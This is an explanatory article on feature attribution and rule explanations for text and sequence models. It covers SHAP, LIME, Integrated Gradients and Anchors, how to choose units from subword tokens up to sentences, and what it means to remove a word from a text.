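# Feature attribution and rule explanations for text and sequence models

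## What attribution scores and rules are, and why text is harder than a table

A machine-learning model that sorts loan applications or film reviews usually returns an answer with no reason attached. A *local explanation* is an account of one such answer: why the model turned down this applicant, or took this review for a positive one. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, contrast it with a *global* explanation, which covers a model's reasoning over its whole range of data. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.)

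Local explanations often take one of two forms. *Feature attribution* gives each part of the input an *attribution score*, a number for how much that part raised or lowered the model's output. The parts can be pixels in an image or fragments of a text (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Building Bridges, Not Walls*). A *rule explanation* is an if-then statement with a few conditions. As long as those conditions hold, the output almost always stays the same, however the rest of the input changes.

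*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates attribution scores with a model that diagnoses flu. Next to the diagnosis, the doctor sees a short weighted list in which "sneeze" and "headache" count for flu and "no fatigue" counts against it. Doctors know things about flu that the model may not capture, so they can check the list against what they know.

### One loan, two explanations

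Both forms are easiest to see with loan data. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) uses the German Credit dataset, a standard test set covering 1,000 loan applicants. The dataset has twenty columns, such as credit history, bank balance and employment, plus a label of high or low risk for each applicant. Each column is a *feature*. Every applicant has a value for it, a given value means the same thing in every row, and a person can read the column's name.

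Suppose a model puts one applicant's probability of default at 0.50, while the average over all applicants is 0.20. (These numbers are invented.) The probability of default is the *target score*, the single number that needs explaining. A list of attribution scores might give credit history +0.25, loan amount +0.10, length of employment −0.05, and the other seventeen columns zero. The scores add up to 0.30, which is exactly the gap between 0.20 and 0.50. The name for this property is *completeness*, and not every method has it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods share one additive template:

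g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₘzₘ

Each z is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is missing, φ₀ is the output when every feature is missing, and the remaining φs are the scores.

A rule for a loan contains conditions instead of weights. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explained a model that predicts which loans on the Lending Club website will go bad. For one applicant, the rule was to predict a bad loan if the FICO score (an American credit score) is 649 or less. For another, it was to predict a good loan if the FICO score is between 649 and 699 and the loan is between $5,400 and $10,000. Such a rule is called an *anchor* if the prediction stays the same at least 95% of the time when the conditions hold and the rest of the row varies. It applies only to applicants who meet its conditions.

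American lenders already have to give rejected applicants roughly a list of top-ranked features without the scores. The consumer-finance regulator, the CFPB, requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal, and advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, but a lender can list "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

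Most methods for getting scores or rules out of a model treat part of the input as unknown and measure how the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 methods that use this kind of *removal*. According to the paper, three choices define a method: how it removes a feature, which output it examines, and how it summarizes the results as scores or a set of important features.

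Removing a feature is difficult even in a table, because most models need a value in every column. The usual fix is to substitute the column's average, or to substitute values from other applicants' rows and average the outputs. Lundberg and Lee derive the plain average only by assuming that the columns are independent and the model is linear. Neither assumption is quite true of real loans. For example, combining the average length of employment with an age of eighteen describes an applicant who cannot exist. Covert and colleagues argue that only averaging over the values that plausibly go with the columns still known is consistent with the axioms of probability, but this is hard to compute. Still, a loan officer would understand what it means to replace an unknown income with the average.

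### What breaks when the input is text

Text has no columns to average over. The third word of one review has nothing to do with the third word of another, and one review may have eight words while the next has eight hundred. A language model takes in *subword tokens*, fragments that are often shorter than a word. In an example from *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021), "deftly" splits into "def" and "##tly". The network then represents each token by an *embedding*, which is a list of numbers. The embedding for "good" might start with 0.2, −1.1, 0.7 and continue for hundreds more.

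Those numbers are a text model's closest equivalent to a table's columns, but people can't interpret them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore separate the features that the model uses from the representation that the explanation uses. For text, their explanation uses a row of ones and zeros that records which words are present. A *unit* is a piece of input that receives one score, and with text someone has to choose what counts as a unit.

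Income in a table means the same thing whatever the other columns contain, but a word's meaning can depend on the surrounding words and their order. "Play" is a verb in "I want to play ball" and a noun in "I went to a play yesterday", and the rules in *Anchors* for a model that labels parts of speech depend on the preceding word. Negation is a bigger problem. In the same paper, a list of scores for the sentence "This movie is not bad" gives "not" a positive influence, and a reader who applies that score to "not good" will get the model's behavior backwards. The anchor is a rule about both words, which predicts positive if "not" and "bad" are both present.

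The running example is a toy classifier that checks a review for only two words. Its target score is the probability that the review is positive.

| Words present | Probability of a positive review |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "good" | 0.9 |
| "not good" | 0.1 |

A probability below 0.5 counts as negative. By itself, "good" is strong evidence for a positive review, yet "not good" gets the lowest probability of the four, 0.1. The table doesn't determine how much "good" contributed to that 0.1, and the methods calculate it differently.

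**Text has no neutral value.** Scores need a *baseline*, an input that stands for "no information". For a loan, it might be the average applicant. For an image, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggest a black picture, which is a valid input and which a person would also call an absence of signal. For text, they use an embedding of all zeros, but concede that it does not correspond to any valid text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents the limit of unimportance. That may well hold for the networks they tried, but it is an argument about the geometry of a trained network and does little to explain what it would mean for a sentence to lack a word. Deleting the word is no more neutral, since removing "not" from "not good" leaves a fluent phrase with the opposite meaning.

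A reviewer who hated a film tends to say so more than once, which makes much of the evidence in the review redundant. Deleting any one word from "dull, slow and lifeless" may barely change the prediction, so a method that removes one word at a time could give all three low scores. Tables can have redundant columns too, but redundancy is very common in long texts.

Some evidence suggests that attribution methods perform worse when the signal is spread across a text. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared several methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. Several were competitive when the answer depended on a single stretch of text, as in factual recall and reading comprehension. On IMDb film reviews, where sentiment is spread over many tokens, every method degraded sharply except the one the paper introduces. That exception would need independent confirmation, but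 the drop among the other methods is more relevant here. The methods ranked in the same order on five further model families.

**Output that is text.** A loan model returns one number, but a translation system returns a sentence and a chatbot may return several pages. Sundararajan and colleagues handled translation by explaining the probability of each output token separately. When "good morning ladies and gentlemen" was translated into German, the attribution for "und" went mostly to "and", and the attribution for "morgen" mostly to "morning".

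That works well when the output follows the input nearly word for word. For a free-form answer, one option is to hold the response fixed and use its log-probability given the prompt as the target score, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) does in its tests. Another is to explain each generated token in terms of all the tokens before it, which include the prompt and the *generated prefix*, the part of the answer the model has already written. A 100-token prompt and a 50-token answer then produce 6,225 scores. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages a grid of such scores into one score for each pair of sentences.

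Neither option has a settled theory. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) says that Shapley values, the game-theoretic scores that Lundberg and Lee popularized, have no well-founded theory for open-ended generation.

### What a good explanation would have to be

*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what actually drives the model's output. Lyu and colleagues distinguish this from *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. An explanation can be strong on one and very weak on the other. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen. Among the words with the most weight were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. The explanation was implausible as a guide to recognizing atheists, but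 it accurately described the classifier, which was trained on data where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. It is more dangerous when an explanation is plausible but unfaithful, as when a loan model relies on race and the explanation lists only income and credit history.

*Stability* is how little an explanation changes when nothing relevant to the prediction has changed. If someone removes a stray comma from a review and the prediction stays the same, the top-ranked words should stay the same too.

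Researchers often measure the similarity of two explanations by *top-k overlap*, the share of highest-scored units they have in common. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* compares two sentiment models that differ only in their random starting values. Both classify the same film review as positive. For one model the six top tokens are "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie". For the other they are "heart", "##tly", "suspense", "at", "yarn" and "def". Two tokens appear on both lists and ten appear on at least one, so the overlap by the Jaccard index (intersection over union) is 2/10, or 20%. Krishna and colleagues divide by k instead, which would give 2/6, or 33%, so it helps to check which version a paper reports.

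Even an overlap of 20% is ambiguous. Two models with different starting values are two different models, and they may have reached the same verdict for different reasons, in which case the explanations *should* differ. (On another review in the same work, the two models' top five tokens matched completely.)

Krishna and colleagues used six attribution methods to explain the same predictions, on tables and on sentences from news articles, and found that the methods disagreed more on the news sentences. Among the top eleven words, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. They suggest this is because text has more features.

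Part of the gap is due to chance overlap. One of their tables, on criminal defendants, has seven columns, and they compared the top five. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three members, and random picks would share 71% on average. Random picks of 11 words from a typical 44-word text would share only 25%. The 0.61 overlap they report on news for two closely related gradient methods is well above that level. Users still see real disagreement, but the difference in chance overlap makes it weaker evidence that the methods themselves work worse on text.

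### From tables and images to generated answers

Several of the basic ideas came from image recognition. Zhang and colleagues trace removal back to a 2014 method called Occlusion, which covered parts of a picture with grey squares and measured the change in the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* introduced LIME in 2016, which fits a simple *surrogate* model to imitate the real one near a single input. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee's SHAP unified the various additive scores under the Shapley value, and Sundararajan and colleagues introduced Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's sensitivity along a path from the baseline to the input. Anchors added rules in 2018.

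Early work on these methods already included text. The LIME paper used the newsgroup posts, the Integrated Gradients paper covered question classification and translation, and *Anchors* covered tables, text and images. But the newsgroup classifier used single words without regard to order, so its input amounts to a table with one column for each word in the vocabulary. The difficulties above are much greater when a network processes each word in the context of its neighbors.

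Networks such as BERT and its relatives were widely used by 2021, but the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) still built its examples on sentiment classification. Most explanation methods applied to tasks with a text as input and a single class as output.

Much of the work since then has been on generative models, and researchers still borrow from image research. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) presents a method for Llama-type models, which generate one token at a time. The method adapts a technique first built for CLIP, a network that matches pictures to captions.

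## Choosing the unit: subword tokens, words, phrases or sentences

An average film review in the IMDb dataset has 232 words in 10 sentences. An explanation of a model's prediction could score each subword token, word, phrase or sentence. The choice affects what a reader can learn from a score and how much computation it takes. Many methods remove units in combination, and n units have 2ⁿ subsets, so 10 sentences have 1,024 subsets and 232 words have about 7 × 10⁶⁹.

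### Subword tokens and how to merge them

Subword tokens are the model's input, so scoring them requires no further decision about how to divide the text. But tokenizers, the programs that produce these tokens, split text mostly by how often strings of letters occur, and the results can be hard to read. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "ailments", which becomes "ai", "lm" and "ents". *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) mentions that a tokenizer can split "spending" into "sp" and "ending". Someone who saw that "ending" highlighted in a film review would probably think it referred to the end of the film.

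The pieces also vary from model to model. In *Revisiting subword tokenization*, Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024) compared how tokenizers split "anticlinal", a geology term. BERT's tokenizer splits it into "anti", "clin" and "al", GPT-4's into "antic", "l" and "inal", and Llama-2's into four pieces. Across 2,089 English words with a negative prefix or suffix, such as "unintended", no tokenizer tested kept the prefix or suffix as a separate token more than 75% of the time.

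Even so, the models mostly recognized the negation. One of them, Flan-T5, also gave the right answer for 95.8% of 330 words that aren't negations but contain a token that looks like a negative affix. Truong and colleagues conclude that Flan-T5 combines information from all of a word's pieces. If so, a separate score for "un" or "antic" isn't very useful, and it makes sense to give the whole word one score.

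The pieces' scores then have to become a word's score somehow, and the obvious options are the sum, the average and the largest. Suppose a classifier looks for signs of illness in the phrase "chronic painless ailments", and its tokenizer splits "painless" into "pain" and "less". (The scores are invented.)

| Word | Scores of the pieces | Sum | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "chronic" | +0.20 | 0.20 | **0.20** | 0.20 |
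| "painless" | +0.30, −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | **0.30** |
| "ailments" | +0.15, +0.10, +0.05 | **0.30** | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Each rule ranks a different word first. Only summing preserves completeness. The six piece scores add up to 0.60, as do the three word sums, while the averages add up to 0.35 and the largest scores to 0.65. But summing favors words that the tokenizer splits into many pieces, which tend to be rare words. Averaging removes that advantage but dilutes the score of a word whose evidence is concentrated in one piece. Taking the largest score keeps that piece's score but discards the others, including the score for the "less" that reverses "pain".

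There is no standard rule for combining token scores into scores for words or sentences. Zafar and colleagues averaged the scores of a word's subword tokens when they highlighted words for human readers, but added up token scores when they needed a score for a sentence. Two tools can therefore rank the same words differently even if their token scores are identical.

### Words, and how people read them

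Words are easier to read than subword tokens, and they allow comparisons between models with different tokenizers. A single word also leaves out some context, so "not" and "good" get separate scores in "not good".

Some languages put more meaning into a single word than others. Altinok (2026), in *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale*, gives the Turkish verb "gelmeyecekti", roughly "was not going to come", which consists of the stem "gel" (come) and the suffixes "me" (not), "yecek" (future) and "ti" (past). A single score for this word combines the verb with its negation, which are separate words in English. Scoring the stem and suffixes separately would help, but according to Altinok, standard tokenizers often split stems or blur the boundaries between suffixes. Altinok evaluates tokenizers rather than explanations, so we can only guess how much this affects attribution scores.

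Even units that are easy to read can mislead people. Most tools show word scores as colored highlights, and Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people read the colors correctly in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. Fifty crowdworkers each saw 150 review sentences and rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colors showed random scores, so nothing about the word itself should have affected the 7,500 ratings.

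Many things besides color affected participants' ratings. Short words got lower ratings than their color warranted, while short sentences and strongly positive or negative words raised ratings. Capitalization, the word's grammatical role and the number of sentences a participant had already seen also had an effect. Word length may have mattered because a longer word has a larger colored area, and its effect disappeared when Schuff and colleagues replaced the colors with bar charts. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced several of these effects on Wikipedia texts, using both Shapley-based and random scores, and also examined the influence of surrounding words.

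These studies covered only single words. But if colored area is the problem, it should be worse when a highlighted clause is next to a highlighted word, as happens in tools with units of unequal size.

### Phrases and names

Some words mean little on their own. Miglani and colleagues use a prompt that describes Dave, a lawyer from Palm Coast, FL, and ends with "His personal interests include". A model might continue with golf, hiking and cooking. Removing or replacing only "Palm" leaves the name of a city that doesn't exist in Florida. The model's output may then change because the prompt has become strange, so the resulting score would be weak evidence of whether the model associates living in Palm Coast with golf.

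Captum, an open-source explanation library from Meta, therefore lets users define their own units. In this example, the user writes the prompt as a template with slots for the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun. "Palm Coast" gets one score, and the method can replace it with another real city, such as Seattle. The city had the highest score for golf, at +1.08, followed by "lawyer" at +0.76 and the state at +0.61. "Dave" and "His" both counted for golf and against cooking, which suggests the model associates hobbies with gender.

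Slots can still depend on each other. Replacing the city but not the state produces "Seattle, FL". Miglani and colleagues suggest grouping such pairs so that the method changes both at once, but then the pair gets a single score, which can't show whether the city or the state mattered. The rest of the template gets no score, so if "personal interests" leads the model to mention golf, the explanation can't show it.

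A unit can also be much longer than a phrase. In another example, Miglani and colleagues scored, each as a whole, four sample reviews in a prompt that showed a model how to label sentiment. All four lowered the model's confidence that a new, favorable review was positive, including a sample that was favorable (−0.28). Token scores would have split this result across dozens of tokens.

### Sentences: adding up scores or removing the whole

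One way to score a sentence is to add up its tokens' scores, and the other is to remove the whole sentence and see what changes. Zafar and colleagues call these the *indirect* and *direct* methods.

Adding up the scores of a phrase's words can give a very different result from scoring the phrase directly. The toy classifier from the previous section gives "not good" a 0.1 probability of being positive. Deleting "not" raises this to 0.9, so a method that deletes one word at a time gives "not" a score of −0.8. Deleting only "good" raises it to 0.4, for a score of −0.3. These scores sum to −1.1, but deleting both words raises the probability only to 0.5, so the phrase's direct score is −0.4.

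Methods with completeness avoid that error because their scores must add up to the total change, but they can still divide the total differently depending on the unit. Suppose the target score for the sarcastic review "Great film. Not." falls by 0.6 only if all three words are present. A Shapley value is a unit's average effect over all orders in which the units could be added. When the units are words, the last word added gets the whole −0.6, and each word is last in a third of the orders, so each gets −0.2. Adding these up by sentence gives "Great film" −0.4 and "Not" −0.2. When the units are sentences, each is last in half the orders and gets −0.3. Adding up word scores therefore gives the first sentence twice the weight of the second only because it has twice as many words.

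If no joint effect crosses a sentence boundary, a sentence's exact Shapley value is the same whether it is computed directly or by summing the values of its tokens. In practice, methods estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets, and the sum contains the error in every token's estimate. Computing sentence values directly also leaves far fewer subsets to sample from.

### The comparison in *More Than Words*

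Zafar and colleagues were among the first to test sentences against tokens systematically. They used three datasets:

- 50,000 IMDb reviews, labeled positive or negative;
- 14,438 medical abstracts, labeled with one of five kinds of condition;
- 41,460 Wikipedia articles, labeled promotional or neutral, with an average of 2,603 words and 117 sentences.

On each dataset they trained four classifiers: BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller, distilled version of each. They computed Shapley-based scores (SHAP) for 1,000 texts per dataset and compared the top 25% of units using the Jaccard index.

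SHAP samples subsets at random, so running it twice on the same model and text can produce different rankings. Over ten runs, direct sentence scores overlapped more than token scores in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with median improvements of 12 to 67 percentage points. Indirect sentence scores overlapped less than token scores in eight of the 12, so most of the gain seems to come from having fewer units to estimate rather than from sentences being inherently more stable. The sampling budget was 2,048 subsets plus two per unit, which is enough to cover all 1,024 subsets of a ten-sentence review. A Wikipedia article with 117 sentences has far too many subsets to cover, and the improvement there was smaller, at 12 to 36 points.

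Zafar and colleagues also compared pairs of models that differed only in their random starting values. Direct sentence scores overlapped more than token scores in eight of the 12 cases, by 5 to 22 points. For BERT on IMDb, the top quarter of sentences was identical in 53% of reviews, while the top quarter of tokens was never identical. This contrast overstates the difference, because exact matches are much easier with fewer units. In a review with eight sentences, the top quarter is two sentences, so the overlap can only be 0, 1/3 or 1, whereas an exact match among dozens of tokens is very unlikely. Chance alone doesn't explain the improvement, since the overlap between random picks would average about 18% for two sentences out of eight and 14% for a long list of tokens.

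The other four cases were the Wikipedia classifiers, where sentence scores overlapped 4 to 25 points less than token scores. Zafar and colleagues don't explain this. On the same articles, sentence scores were more consistent across reruns than token scores, so sampling noise isn't an obvious cause. Perhaps a promotional tone is spread over so many sentences that two equally good models can rely on different ones.

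Integrated Gradients works on token embeddings, so Zafar and colleagues could only use the indirect method with it. Across retrained models, its sentence scores overlapped more than its token scores in seven of the 12 cases and tied in one. But the sentence scores did badly in a different test, which compares a trained model with a copy whose final layers have random weights. The two models' explanations should differ, because the copy has lost what those layers learned. With Integrated Gradients, the sentence rankings of the two models were more alike than the token rankings in ten of the 12 cases, so a sentence ranking can evidently be stable without reflecting what the model learned. With SHAP, the token rankings were more alike in ten of the 12.

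Coarser units also show less precisely which words drive a prediction. Zafar and colleagues removed the highest-scored units until the prediction changed. On average, they had to remove between 15% and 39% of the text with SHAP token scores, depending on the model and dataset, and between 50% and 65% with direct sentence scores. Removing a sentence takes out the two or three words that affect the prediction, but also many that don't.

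### Do sentence highlights help people?

In the last part of *More Than Words*, Zafar and colleagues paid annotators to label IMDb reviews and Wikipedia articles. One group saw plain text, another saw highlighted words, and a third saw highlighted sentences. Both kinds of highlight covered 10% of the text, and the researchers cut sentences short where necessary.

| Highlights | Accuracy on IMDb | Accuracy on Wikipedia | Average time for 50 Wikipedia articles |
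|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 62% | 2,292 seconds |
| Words | 80% | 61% | 3,134 seconds |
| Sentences | 84% | 65% | 2,047 seconds |

Sentence highlights did better than word highlights on both datasets, but the evidence is weak. Zafar and colleagues describe sentence highlights as significantly better for human understanding. However, neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.03 and p = 0.10, against a threshold of 0.017). The difference in time looks large, but each group had only 12 to 15 annotators, and their times varied a lot.

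In the IMDb column, however, annotators did best with no highlights. Most people can already tell whether a review is positive, and colored text may distract them. Zafar and colleagues suggest that highlights are more useful for difficult tasks. The Wikipedia result fits this explanation, but two datasets are too few to establish it.

### Letting users or programs draw the boundaries

Newer tools allow units of different sizes within the same text. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is an interactive tool that starts from words, sentences or paragraphs and lets users mark off their own segments. It then removes various combinations of segments, collects ten answers from the model for each combination, and estimates Shapley values from the share of answers that meet a condition, such as containing "no".

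In their example, GPT-4o-mini has to decide whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer. The restaurant serves only steak tartare and the customer doesn't eat raw meat, so the model correctly advises against it. Sentence scores pointed to the two relevant sentences, but not to the facts inside them. The user then separated phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish", and these received high scores. The explanation's fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96. (CafGa measures fidelity by removing or adding the highest-scored segments first and tracking how quickly the prediction changes. It counts the words changed rather than the segments, so that large segments gain no unfair advantage.)

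Boyle and colleagues had ten people create explanations with the tool, then asked four judges with machine-learning experience to compare them with explanations from two automatic methods, PartitionSHAP and MExGen. MExGen scores large units first and then splits only the most important ones. The judges preferred the human-made explanation 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. These percentages are based on at most 40 choices, since four judges compared ten sets of explanations.

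The judges' preference also measures plausibility. People who draw their own boundaries will tend to isolate the phrases they find relevant, and other people will tend to agree with them. The fidelity score is a useful check on this, but users weaken the check if they keep redrawing the segments until the score looks good.

FeatureSHAP, a tool for programmers, segments the input automatically (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*). A language model divides a programming request into blocks, such as a summary, a requirement or a special case, and a parser splits source code between statements. FeatureSHAP then removes blocks and measures how similar the new output is to the original. An earlier version of the paper (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a 200-token input becomes eight blocks,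 which reduces the number of subsets from 2²⁰⁰ to 256.

For code generation, FeatureSHAP needed about seven altered prompts per explanation, while TokenSHAP, which scores individual tokens, needed about 142. With GPT-4.1-nano, the cost fell from about $0.015 to $0.002 and the time from about 51 seconds to 15.

To test accuracy, Vitale and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt and kept only the cases where the output stayed exactly the same. A good method should give that sentence a score near zero. FeatureSHAP's average scores were between 0.010 and 0.049, and TokenSHAP's were between 0.041 and 0.102. The test suits FeatureSHAP because the irrelevant sentence always formed its own block. Real prompts often mix relevant and irrelevant material in the same sentence.

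The segmentation isn't perfectly repeatable either. When the language model divided the same prompt ten times, it produced the same blocks in about 86% of runs on average, but in only 20% of runs for the least consistent prompt. Dividing the prompt into different units can change the scores even if the model under study behaves identically.

Vitale and colleagues also showed six explanations to 37 practitioners, mostly PhD and master's students, with seven from industry. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. But the faithfulness question asked whether participants agreed that the most highlighted parts were the most important. Nobody can tell what drives a model by looking at its prompt, so the answers measure plausibility, as defined in the previous section. One participant warned that a programmer might accept code that handles the highlighted requirements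 well and overlook the others.

Vitale and colleagues acknowledged in the earlier version that a model may rely on statistical cues or fragments of words that don't match the chosen blocks. A block's score still correctly describes the effect of removing the block, but it doesn't show which part of the block caused that effect.

### How fine a split can a fixed budget support?

The rerun results suggest that small units are harder to score reliably, and Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, offer a mathematical reason. They treat an explanation as a message that someone has to reconstruct by querying the model with parts of the input removed. If k of the d units matter, and every set of k is equally likely at the start, then identifying the right set takes

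H = log₂(d choose k) bits,

where "d choose k" is the number of ways to pick k units out of d. Finding two important sentences among ten takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. Finding two important words among 200 takes 14.3 bits, and finding five takes 31.2.

Each query can supply at most C bits of information, a limit that Karakaya and Ercetin call the capacity, so T queries supply at most T × C bits. If C were 0.1 bits, an invented figure, a hundred queries would supply at most 10 bits, which might be enough for the sentences but can't be enough for the words. Karakaya and Ercetin prove that when an explanation requires more than C bits per query, the probability of identifying the wrong set approaches 1 as the problem grows, whatever the method. A fixed budget of queries therefore has a *critical resolution*, the largest number of units it can support.

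They illustrated this with a photograph of an astronaut and a simple artificial model that responded only to the brightness of the face. With 300 queries, the scores located the face well when the image had far fewer than 150 regions. The scores got rapidly worse as the number of regions increased beyond that, and were close to useless as it approached 300.

That experiment probably makes the theoretical limit look stricter than it is. H grows slowly, and going from ten units to 200 multiplies the bits needed to find two of them by less than three. The collapse near 300 regions has a simpler explanation. The experiment used a form of linear regression to estimate a separate score for every region, and regression works poorly when there are as many unknowns as measurements. In another of their experiments, with 12 units of which two mattered, an exhaustive search for the best pair succeeded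 with fewer queries than standard regression methods. Such a search is far too slow for long texts, so in practice users will run into the regression limit. The theorem also concerns finding exactly the right set, but a list with four of the five important words would often be good enough.

Karakaya and Ercetin extend the argument to text by analogy. They suggest that a tokenizer that splits words into too many pieces could push TokenSHAP past the critical resolution, but they leave the experiment to future work.

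## What it means to remove a word from a text

With the units chosen, the simplest removal-based score for one of them is a difference:

score of unit i = f(x) − f(x without i)

Here x is the text and f is the target score. One run of the model gives the first term. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) points out that the second term has no exact definition. Whoever computes it has to decide what goes in the removed word's place.

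### Seven ways to remove "masterpiece"

Harbecke and Alt use the review "It's a masterpiece." The table shows what happens to its last word under each common form of removal.

| Form of removal | What the model receives | Question it answers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "It's a." | What would the model predict for the shorter text? | Any model |
| Unknown-word token | "It's a" and a code for an unrecognized word | What if this word were unreadable? | A tokenizer with such a code |
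| Mask token | "It's a" and a code for a hidden word | What if a word were here but hidden? | A model that learned what the code means |
| Padding | "It's a" and a filler token | What if filler stood here? | A tokenizer with a padding token |
| Zero embedding | "It's a" and a list of zeros | What if this position held no signal? | Access to the embeddings |
| Blocked attention | The full sentence, but no other position can read "masterpiece" | What if the other words could not use this one? | Access to the network's attention settings |
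| Sampled replacement | "It's a classic", "It's a failure" and so on, averaged | How does this word compare with likely alternatives? | A second model that proposes words |

Each removal requires one extra run of the model with the first six forms, while sampling can require hundreds. Deletion and sampling work on any model that accepts text, including one available only over the internet. Deletion moves all later words forward, whereas the other forms usually leave them in place.

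A deletion can also create a false statement. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains language models that read table rows as text, gives the example of "Age: 50". Deleting the "5" leaves "Age: 0", which describes a newborn. TabSHAP therefore omits the whole field.

The mask token comes from models such as BERT, which learn by filling in hidden words. Llama-type models learn to predict the next token instead, and most never see a mask token in training. If a model hasn't learned what the token means, it is just an unfamiliar symbol. Researchers still use mask tokens with these models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) substitutes one chosen for each model and calls this kind of replacement standard for text. Diffusion language models are an exception among generative models because they generate text by filling in masked positions. *Scaling Inherently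 Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that such a model learns to treat the mask as "no information at this position".

Padding exists to make texts in a batch equally long, and models normally ignore it. According to the *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024), the tokenizers of large general-purpose models commonly lack a padding token, and developers often substitute the token that marks the end of a text. (Some papers call padding "zero" because it is token number 0 in BERT's vocabulary. It is not the same as an embedding of zeros.)

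Padding that the model does read can have large effects. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) put up to 128 padding tokens in front of prompts to ten models and made the models read them. Four or more tokens made the answers of Llama-2 and one small Qwen model drastically worse. Llama-2-7B answered "Are you a human?" normally after one or two padding tokens and returned nothing after eight. The padding barely affected Google's Gemma models. Replacing a single word with a padding token may therefore do little harm, but methods that replace many words at once could cause problems on some models.

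### Strange inputs

Most forms of removal produce *out-of-distribution* text, meaning text unlike anything the model saw in training. The change in the target score then reflects both the loss of the word and the strangeness of the resulting text, and these effects can't be separated using that single number.

Harbecke and Alt imagine a classifier that treats ungrammatical text as negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives "It's a masterpiece" a 0.95 probability of being positive and any broken sentence 0.20. Deleting either "a" or "masterpiece" breaks the sentence and lowers the probability to 0.20, so each word gets a score of +0.75. In a negative review that already gets 0.20, no deletion changes the probability, so every word gets zero.

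Real classifiers show milder versions of this. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020), a model gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with padding lowers this to 0.890, which cuts the odds almost sixfold. Replacing it with "a" gives 0.977, so the comma seems to matter very little.

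A prediction can also stay the same on a strange input when it ought to change. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They gave one model a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It correctly answered that he spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments, with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to the word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

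Feng and colleagues could cut questions about paragraphs and pictures to an average of 2.3 words, and sentences in a logical-inference task to 1.5. When people were given the shortened questions, their score on the paragraph questions fell from 81 to 32, and their accuracy on the picture questions fell from 76% to 41%.

The search was designed to find such cases, and it left the paragraphs and pictures intact, so a model could still guess a likely answer from them. The models also predate BERT. But Feng and colleagues propose a cause that could also apply to newer models, which is that ordinary training doesn't teach a classifier to be unsure about nonsense. When they trained the models to be uncertain on the shortened inputs, the paragraph questions could only be cut to 5.0 words, and accuracy on normal questions didn't fall.

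### Is the strangeness an error?

This doesn't necessarily make the scores wrong. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a paragraph says where two football teams practiced, and a question asks about one of them, the Broncos. Their procedure deleted "Broncos" first because the model's answer didn't depend on it. They argue that the word's low score is correct and exposes a flaw in the model.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that when a given trained model's confidence drops after words are replaced, the replacement clearly caused the drop. But they object that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data. On inputs unlike its training data, a model's output depends heavily on things like its random starting values.

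Their example is a BERT model trained to predict the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word always leaves a lone mask token, so the score for "awful" is f("awful") − f(mask), and the score for "superb" is f("superb") − f(mask). The model never learned a value for f(mask). If retraining moved f(mask) from 0.3 to 0.6, every word's score would fall by 0.3, even if the model's outputs for actual words stayed the same.

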